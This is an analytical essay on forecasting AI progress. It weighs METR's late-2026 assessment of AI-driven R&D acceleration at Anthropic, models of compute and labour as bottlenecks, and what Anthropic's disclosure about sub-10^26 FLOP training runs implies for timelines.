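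In another November post, *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) warns against confusing the chance of an explosion with the date when AI fully automates AI research. METR's assessment of Anthropic that month persuaded him that automation would come sooner, but he thought it provided little evidence about scale-dependence. A low r would lengthen the time between automated AI research and AI that can do nearly all other cognitive work, but it wouldn't delay the automation itself. Davidson expects automation to make progress much faster even without an explosion.

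## Whether experiments or researchers limit AI progress

How much automation speeds up AI research depends partly on chips. A company whose model could do research could run thousands of copies of it, but each copy would need chips to test its ideas. If AI companies are mainly short of researchers, progress speeds up as soon as AI can do researchers' work. If they are mainly short of research compute, which is used for experiments rather than a model's final training run, progress speeds up only as fast as they can get more chips.

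AI may be able to produce ideas faster than anyone can build data centres. So if compute matters less than forecasters assume, that is a reason to expect faster progress once AI does the research. The argument for longer timelines depends on compute mattering more.

### Erdil's twenty years

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil argued for long timelines. His median estimate was about 20 years until AI could do every job that people can do remotely, and he gave about a 30% chance that this would happen within ten.

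Erdil started from revenue, because no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can take over. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in remote jobs. He scaled this up to the world, adjusted it down because poorer countries have fewer remote jobs, and got about $20 trillion. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its recent rate, but he doubted that it would. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, and then its growth slowed about tenfold. He thought it most plausible that AI revenue's growth rate would fall by around 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1.4 years, and seven doublings take 26 years instead of seven.

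He also estimated how much compute AIs would need to do the work once they had learned it. He expected them to become slower and more expensive, relative to people, as they took on longer and messier tasks. At first they would need at least as much compute as the brains of the workers they replaced. At Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second for each brain, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 equalled about four million brains. He estimated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy roughly ten times the computing power of all human brains.

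Both estimates assume that AI won't greatly speed up its own development first. Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He thought a researcher's job was about as hard to automate as other remote work, and that a shortage of experiments and data would hold back even a huge number of automated researchers. He admitted that these arguments were not very strong, and said that if they were wrong, such an acceleration would be about as likely as not. Otherwise, he expected no substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy, which would then also produce more chips and data.

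AI revenue growth hasn't slowed yet. Erdil estimated the whole industry's revenue at perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year, and by Todd's count OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July 2026. They would need seven or eight more doublings to reach $20 trillion, so it is too early to say whether growth will fade as Erdil expected.

### Task length in proportion to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how slower growth in compute would change a forecast of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks that AI can finish half of the time, measured by how long they would take a person. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months while compute grew at a steady rate.

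Their model has two equations:

horizon = F(A × C)

yearly gain in A = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a horizon. E is research compute, λ determines how much running more experiments helps, and β determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate stays steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, and the model soon settles into that state when research compute grows steadily. Algorithms then improve at λ/β times the growth rate of research compute. If training compute grows at the same rate as research compute, effective compute grows at 1 + λ/β times that rate.

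The last step concerns F. The horizon and compute have both grown steadily for years, so each doubling of effective compute must have lengthened the horizon by about the same factor. It follows that

growth rate of horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

where both rates are logarithmic. If compute took twice as long to double, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

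Whitfill and colleagues tested the last step on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the larger models use more compute but nearly the same algorithms as the smaller ones. The horizon rose with compute roughly as the theoretical model requires, and a single slope fitted to all the data explained 91% of the variation. The gains were somewhat smaller for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

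The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, which imply that compute grows at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. This slowdown delays AI that can finish a one-month task half of the time from 2029 to 2033. For one-month tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slowdown. If the gains from compute diminish, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability is seven years instead of two.

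AI labour can't shorten these delays in the model, because the equation for algorithms has no term for labour. Whitfill and colleagues state that this assumption rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, and that their forecast holds only until one begins. In an appendix, they add human researchers, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. With researchers included, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

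The result changes so little because companies hire slowly, even though the appendix gives labour twice the weight of compute in improving algorithms. Suppose compute growth slowed from threefold to 1.7-fold a year, which is half the logarithmic rate. With the appendix's numbers, research labour growing fivefold a year instead of 1.6-fold would make up for the loss. No company could hire that fast for long, but AI might provide the labour. The projected delays are therefore a reasonable forecast if AI does little research, but too long if it does a lot.

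### Longer lead times

Bigger projects take longer to build, which Epoch AI gave in 2025 as another reason to expect slower growth in compute. Nobody knows how well the next thousandfold increase would pay, so investors will probably increase spending in steps and wait to see how much revenue each new model brings in. The larger the step, the longer it takes to get from planning a project to deploying the model.

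| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's estimate comes to roughly one extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase in scale. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. One extra year per tenfold increase would add only about two years over that range, so the longer delay seems to depend on how the waits accumulate from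 one step to the next. Epoch AI also allowed that lead times might grow only half as fast as it estimated. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical.

A slowdown could affect experiments before it affects the largest training runs. Epoch AI noted that companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips, which would leave fewer for research.

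Company accounts show no sign of the slowdown so far. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. But Epoch AI predicted that most of the delay would come when spending is in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which neither company has reached.

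### Four times the labour

If chips do become scarce, the value of automated researchers depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that he credits to Greenblatt:

progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here means the speed at which people work. Redwood Research's April 2026 post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold increase as one where Anthropic would be indifferent between having its current AI and having no AI but technical staff who worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking.

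Quadrupling labour with the same research compute makes progress about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55), while quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. A company needs about 3.5 times the labour to double its pace without extra research compute.

In this formula, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Other formulas have a ceiling. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, and researchers already have more ideas than they can test, progress equals the smaller of labour and compute, and extra labour achieves nothing. A softer version is

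progress = 1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45/research compute)

where labour always helps a little, but can never raise progress above 2.2 times its old rate while compute stays the same. The exponents and weights in these formulas are rough guesses, and the table is only meant to show how the formulas differ.

| Labour | Research compute | Greenblatt's formula | Soft ceiling | Hard ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
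| 4x | Unchanged | 2.1x | 1.7x | 1x |
| 10x | Unchanged | 3.5x | 2.0x | 1x |
| 1,000x | Unchanged | 45x | 2.2x | 1x |
| 4x | 4x | 4x | 4x | 4x |

Whitfill and colleagues' main model treats labour the same way the hard ceiling does, while Erdil's view is closer to the soft ceiling. Ho and Whitfill write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that experts disagree widely about whether limited compute or the difficulty of finding new algorithms would stop AI from compressing several years of progress into one.

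Measurements of today's speed-ups can't easily distinguish Greenblatt's formula from the soft ceiling. With four times the labour, the formula gives a speed-up of 2.1 times and the soft ceiling gives 1.7, a difference smaller than the error in most estimates. With a thousand times the labour, they give 45 and 2.2. A company could therefore observe a speed-up from AI without learning whether more labour would increase it much further.

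### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on current AI R&D speed-ups is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's training compute, staffing, employee surveys, and benchmark results for released and unreleased models. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

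METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress on AECI since October 2025 has been about 1.9 times as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

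METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

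Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment much more for the 80% estimate than for the doubled pace.

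METR does not seem to have expected what it found. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In April, Greenblatt also thought it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff four times as fast, and he wrote in the title of his post that he would "radically shorten" his timelines if it were.

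The findings count against Erdil's expectation that AI research wouldn't speed up much until AI had automated a large part of the economy. They don't refute his doubts about a software-only intelligence explosion, because those doubts were about a tenfold acceleration with little growth in compute, and Anthropic's compute has been growing quickly.

How much sooner AI research becomes fully automated depends on whether the doubled pace lasts. Suppose that full automation would come at the end of 2032 if progress returned to its old pace at the end of 2026. If the pace instead stayed doubled, those six years of progress would take three, and full automation would come at the end of 2029.

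### How much of the speed-up came from chips

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up, but thinks METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI. If AI lets researchers produce and code ideas K times as fast, the company has a strong reason to give them K times as much compute for testing. In Greenblatt's formula, progress is then K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of this gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. If the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI is split the same way, 44% of the acceleration comes from AI and 36% from research compute.

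METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this argument, because a company can run more experiments without making its final training runs larger. The public figures don't confirm it either. Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, and steady growth can't explain a change of pace in late 2025. Research compute could explain the change only if Anthropic began increasing it faster than before, perhaps by moving chips from other uses.

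The split also assumes that the price of extra compute stays about the same however much the company uses. If the price of an additional chip rose 2.5-fold with each doubling of research compute, Anthropic would buy far less compute. Labour would then account for about 80% of the gain in the formula, or 64% of the whole acceleration.

AI can cause a speed-up without being able to continue it alone. If Anthropic bought more research compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, the acceleration wouldn't have happened without AI, and METR could fairly credit AI with both parts of the speed-up. But a forecaster needs to know what happens if the chip supply tightens. On Tadepalli's figures, losing the extra research compute would reduce the speed-up from 2 times to about 1.6, which in the example would delay full automation of AI research from the end of 2029 to late 2030.

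His reading also requires a smaller effect from AI. Doubling progress takes 3.5 times the labour if research compute is fixed, but only twice the labour if compute doubles too. He therefore thinks the findings favour regulations that restrict research compute, which would remove part of the gain even if AI kept getting better at research.

### A gain that came late

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's series of short posts, questions whether AI assistance caused the acceleration at all. It points out that the best scores on the public Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Companies train these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models accounted for most of the speed-up in scores, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025.

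OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each sped up once, by about twofold, at different times. Nobody attributed OpenAI's change in 2024 to AI agents, which weren't good enough then to help much with research. On this account, Anthropic may simply have got the same gain from reinforcement learning about a year later.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first half of the argument, finding strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. The argument would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies are included, since a late gain at one company adds less to the whole field's progress.

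METR's account is partly compatible with this one, because METR also thinks that non-AI factors mattered more in late 2025. The two differ over what sustains the pace now, and the evidence on that question is redacted. Before METR's report, Todd had also suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might just be catching up. He listed an unusually large increase in Anthropic's training compute as another possible explanation, but METR has since ruled that out as the main cause. At that point, he did not think AI was making Anthropic's researchers productive enough to explain the acceleration.

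A later gain from reinforcement learning could imply either of two dates for full automation in the example, depending on whether the faster pace lasts. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's progress stayed at its new, faster rate after the break. If Anthropic's does the same, the pace remains doubled without rising further, and full automation comes at the end of 2029. A 2025 commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* treated the gain as temporary. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with the scale of pretraining, and that if its effect ended soon, it would have brought the long-term trend forward by less than a year in total. The old pace would then return, and full automation would come at the end of 2032.

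The shape of Anthropic's progress doesn't point clearly to one explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader redrew METR's graph and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone. If both occurred, part of the past year's gain wouldn't recur, and the date would be around the summer of 2030.

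Newer data from OpenAI make it harder to say that each company sped up only once. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published on how badly 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predict text from its own codebase after pretraining. Since February 2026 this error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. This is a second acceleration at OpenAI, and it comes from pretraining rather than reinforcement learning, though it doesn't mean that the models' capabilities are improving seven times faster.

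The faster pace could still come from a backlog of research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this explanation, solving its pretraining problems would have let OpenAI apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use its compute overhang. gw isn't certain that this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation. It fits the timing and implies that progress will slow again when the backlog runs out.

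### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, thinks the doubled pace matters more than it first appears to. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she uses that pace to infer how much AI must be affecting individual researchers.

Algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the growth of effective compute, if algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to that growth and training compute is still growing at its old rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. She assumes that labour and research compute matter about equally in finding better algorithms. With research compute on its old trend, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, or about four to nine times.

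Even that may not be enough by now. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to provide more and more help to keep progress at twice its old pace. Cotra guesses that researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, though she considers much higher or lower figures plausible. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

Self-reports like these are weak evidence, and the calculation would give a much lower figure if Tadepalli is right about research compute. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports firmer evidence from a pilot experiment. METR randomly assigned researchers one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot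 doesn't compare AI with no AI, and it covers a single well-specified task. If the same gain applied to all research labour, Greenblatt's formula would give about 1.4 times the progress with research compute unchanged.

Compounding would work like Davidson's feedback loop. In the past year, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If its pace doubles again after every two more years' worth, the next two will take a year, the two after that six months, and the last two three months. Full automation of AI research would then come in the autumn of 2028 instead of at the end of 2029. On this assumption, even a goal a hundred years away at the old pace would take less than two years, so the doubling would have to stop at some point.

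Cotra's own extrapolation is faster. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, by about November 2027. This is not her stated median, but it is much earlier than the 2050 of Bio Anchors. She thinks METR's findings naively point to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers' projections, including *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz quotes a similar estimate from Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

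For progress to compound, extra labour has to keep helping even when research compute grows more slowly, and it has to help by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio r measures the second condition. The first fails if there is a ceiling on how much labour can speed up research. With the soft ceiling in the table, AI could make algorithms improve at most 2.2 times as fast while research compute stayed on its old trend. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, overall progress could then be at most 1.6 times as fast as before.

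METR's central estimate is above the ceiling of 1.6. If AI labour alone produced the doubled pace, that ceiling is too low, and forecasters have less reason to expect limits on experiments to stop the acceleration soon. But 1.6 is well within METR's range, and extra research compute could explain the rest of the speedup. In that case, Anthropic may already be close to the limit of what labour can do without more chips, and the date in the example would be autumn 2030.

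## Anthropic's 2026 disclosure about training compute

On 4 December 2026, a month after METR's assessment, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of those models had advanced the frontier, and many had used considerably less. They said outsiders had usually overestimated the company's training compute.

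In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models and proposed that companies use this measure to set limits on themselves. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's losses. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He thought a company might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP while doing research as fast as it liked.

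The figure of 10^26 comes from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which use it to define a frontier model. In June, Anthropic had proposed lowering the threshold tenfold.

### What the figure covers

"Most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all, and Anthropic gave no number for any individual model. It also didn't publish which new algorithms each Claude uses or how much each algorithm contributed, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 noted in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

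backslashN (2026), citing a clarification by McCandlish, says in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public information about chips, replied that the strongest models could still be above the line. He meant Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, and probably Opus 5.5. The models below the line are probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0.

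The statement also covers only released models. In November Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its benchmark index, AECI, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best model it had released. The total for one run probably leaves out some compute that the run depended on. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8's own run needed less compute partly because Anthropic had already trained Mythos 5.

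Outsiders had some warning that their guesses about training compute were too high. In March 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, reported that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Training runs have grown less than the usual trend would suggest. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model at the 10^26 FLOP threshold used five times as much. If training runs had grown fourfold a year for the three and a half years after GPT-4's release, they would have reached about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

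The losses that 机器之心 reproduces give some idea of where the progress came from instead.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

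The loss didn't change between the two Sonnets, but the score rose by more than ten points, which Kaplan attributes to reinforcement learning. Opus 5.5 has a smaller base model than Fable 5 but predicts text better, which suggests better methods or data, though Anthropic may simply have trained it for longer. Nobody outside the company can tell these explanations apart without knowing how much compute was used to train each model.

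### Correcting an overestimate

Suppose outsiders thought a model had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it had really used 10^26. The model is as capable as before, so its effective compute is unchanged, and the estimate of its algorithms' efficiency has to rise fivefold to make up for the lower physical compute.

Lowering the estimate of a model's training compute doesn't make the model less capable, so it implies that the model was trained more efficiently. A forecaster who lowered the compute figure and left the efficiency alone would wrongly conclude that AI is further from the requirement than it seemed, and would move the date later.

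The correction can also change the estimated growth rates. In the table below, the forecaster compares this model with one from three years earlier, whose compute they had estimated correctly.

| | Before the correction | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the new model | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Yearly growth in training compute | 4x | 2.3x |
| Yearly progress in algorithms | 3x | 5.1x |
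| Yearly growth in effective compute | 12x | 12x |

If both trends continue, the forecast date doesn't move at all. Five orders of magnitude, roughly the gap that Crox estimated, still take 4.6 years. (If outsiders had overestimated the earlier model fivefold too, even the separate rates would stay the same.)

The date does change if training runs grow at a different rate from now on. If they stopped growing, algorithms alone would close the gap in 7 years, compared with 10.5 before the correction. If they grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute does, closing the gap would take 3.8 years, which is also sooner than before the correction. Both new estimates assume that algorithms keep improving 5.1-fold a year.

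The disclosure could also move the date by lowering the estimated compute requirement. Suppose transformative AI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of the model in the example. With present algorithms, the estimated size of that training run falls from 5 × 10^29 to 10^29 FLOP. If the forecaster's estimate of the largest run companies can afford stays the same, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about eight months, assuming effective compute grows 12-fold a year. But if the forecaster based that estimate on the size of past runs, it should fall fivefold too, and the two changes cancel.

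The fivefold figure is only an illustration, but Nesov's own revision is nearly as large. He had guessed that Opus 4 and its successors took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and now considers a run with a quarter as many. He had also assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit, and now suspects that Anthropic used 16-bit. His hardware estimate therefore only halves, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Estimates of the cost in dollars should likewise fall by less than the operation count.

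### Whether there is an overhang

An overhang is existing compute that a better algorithm could use immediately. If companies already own or rent far more chips than their largest training run needs, they can skip part of the wait that compute-based forecasts assume.

To compare a run with a company's budget, one needs its price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

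cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assume a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and a utilization (the share of peak speed that the run achieves) of 15% to 35% in pretraining. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 110 million chip-hours and costs $225 million. The ends of their ranges give costs of $120 million and $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so a run with a lot of it would cost more.

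A training run at the line therefore costs about 2% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In 2023, $225 million would have been half of its spending for the whole year, by You's figures, but its budget has since grown much faster than the typical training run.

Most of it pays for other things. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen propose a standard way for AI companies to report how they use compute. In their example, which uses invented numbers for an imaginary company, research and development on capabilities takes 66%. If Anthropic's share were similar, it would have spent $6.6 billion on this research in the quarter. The table shows how large a training run Anthropic could buy by moving money to the run for three months, and how much ordinary progress the increase over 10^26 FLOP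 would equal at 12-fold growth in effective compute.

| Moved to a single run | Size of the run | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of research compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 months |
| Half of research compute | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 13 months |
| All research compute | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 16 months |
| Everything, including chips that serve users | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 18 months |

The last row isn't a real option, because Anthropic earned $17 billion in that quarter, mostly from customers whose requests run on those chips. The company also has no spare chips, since it wouldn't pay extra to rent more if it did. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about $5 billion of its spending went on short-term compute. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this compute costs significantly more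 than compute under Anthropic's multi-year deals, and that the company blamed it for most of a $567 million operating loss.

Research compute is easier to reallocate. Under Greenblatt's formula, halving it for three months slows progress by 27%, which loses between three and four weeks of progress. That loss is small compared with a gain of 13 months' worth of effective compute, even allowing for the fact that chips in separate data centres can't easily work on one run.

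But the benefit is probably smaller than the table suggests. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov supposes, the 1.5 × 10^27 run would be only five times larger and worth eight months. Under the usual rule for dividing compute between model size and data, a model trained with 15 times the compute would also have about four times as many parameters, so each answer would cost about four times as much.

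Scale alone can also give disappointing results, and OpenAI gained more from spare compute once it had a better algorithm to run. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower pretraining loss than GPT-4o and scored 137 on AECI, ten points higher. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but reached 149 through reinforcement learning.

So an overhang exists, but for methods like today's it is worth roughly a year, and the company would have to give up some experiments to use it. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably have access to less than half of the world's AI compute. But much of the rest runs cloud services and recommendation systems, and doubling a developer's share would add only about three months at 12-fold annual growth.

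The overhang would be very large for a method like the one Byrnes expects. At the same price per FLOP, his 2 × 10^22 FLOP would cost about $45,000, and nearly all existing chips would be available to run copies of the resulting AI.

### Cheap runs and expensive research

The disclosure may suggest that capability takes less compute than forecasters thought, which would point to earlier dates and mean that more companies can afford to compete. A commenter on backslashN's post concluded from it that training a frontier model takes less compute than people believed and that better algorithms are easier to find.

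The post itself was about policy. Under Plan A, a proposed international agreement, companies would publish their algorithms, which is safe only if governments monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Dangerous models are easier to train in secret when they need less compute, so the commenter concluded that a pause couldn't last as long. Nesov was less worried because, if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and 2026 methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

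Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This supports a different reading, that a final run may need little compute only because the company has already used a great deal to find out what works.

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that the final runs of the models it released accounted for 9.6% of that. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. At OpenAI's ratio, a company that spends $225 million on a final run would spend about $2.1 billion on other research compute.

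These ratios measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the gap in computing operations is smaller. It is also unclear whether companies that follow the leaders can skip the experiments. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs suggests they can, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to tell. If followers can skip the experiments, the low cost of final runs is better evidence of how soon a second company could build transformative AI than of how soon the first could.

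The two readings give the same date unless growth in compute slows. The table again assumes a gap of five orders of magnitude and algorithms that now improve 5.1-fold a year. It also assumes that compute for training runs and compute for experiments grow at the same rate. In the last column, when growth in research compute slows, algorithmic progress slows proportionally, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues.

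| Yearly growth in compute | Algorithms don't depend on research compute | Algorithms depend on it fully |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 1.5x | 5.6 years | 13 years |

The true figure is probably between 5.6 and 13 years. The 13-year estimate is too long if AI takes over much of the research, because the model behind it leaves out labour. The 5.6-year estimate depends on the assumption that companies would have found the same algorithms with far fewer experiments. Nothing Anthropic published supports that assumption, and Tadepalli's account of the company's recent acceleration is evidence against it.

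Anthropic's purchases also suggest that it expects to need much more compute. It spent $8.9 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and more than that in the third quarter alone. It has committed to spending another $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Much of this will go toward serving customers, so the total is only weak evidence about how much compute it expects to need for research.

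Better evidence may come from the next large model, whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. Nesov guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 15 times the 10^26 line. If the model is little better than smaller ones trained with the same methods, Kaplan is probably right that a company can stay at the frontier without such large runs. If it is much better, larger runs in 2026 could have produced considerably more capable models than the smaller ones did.
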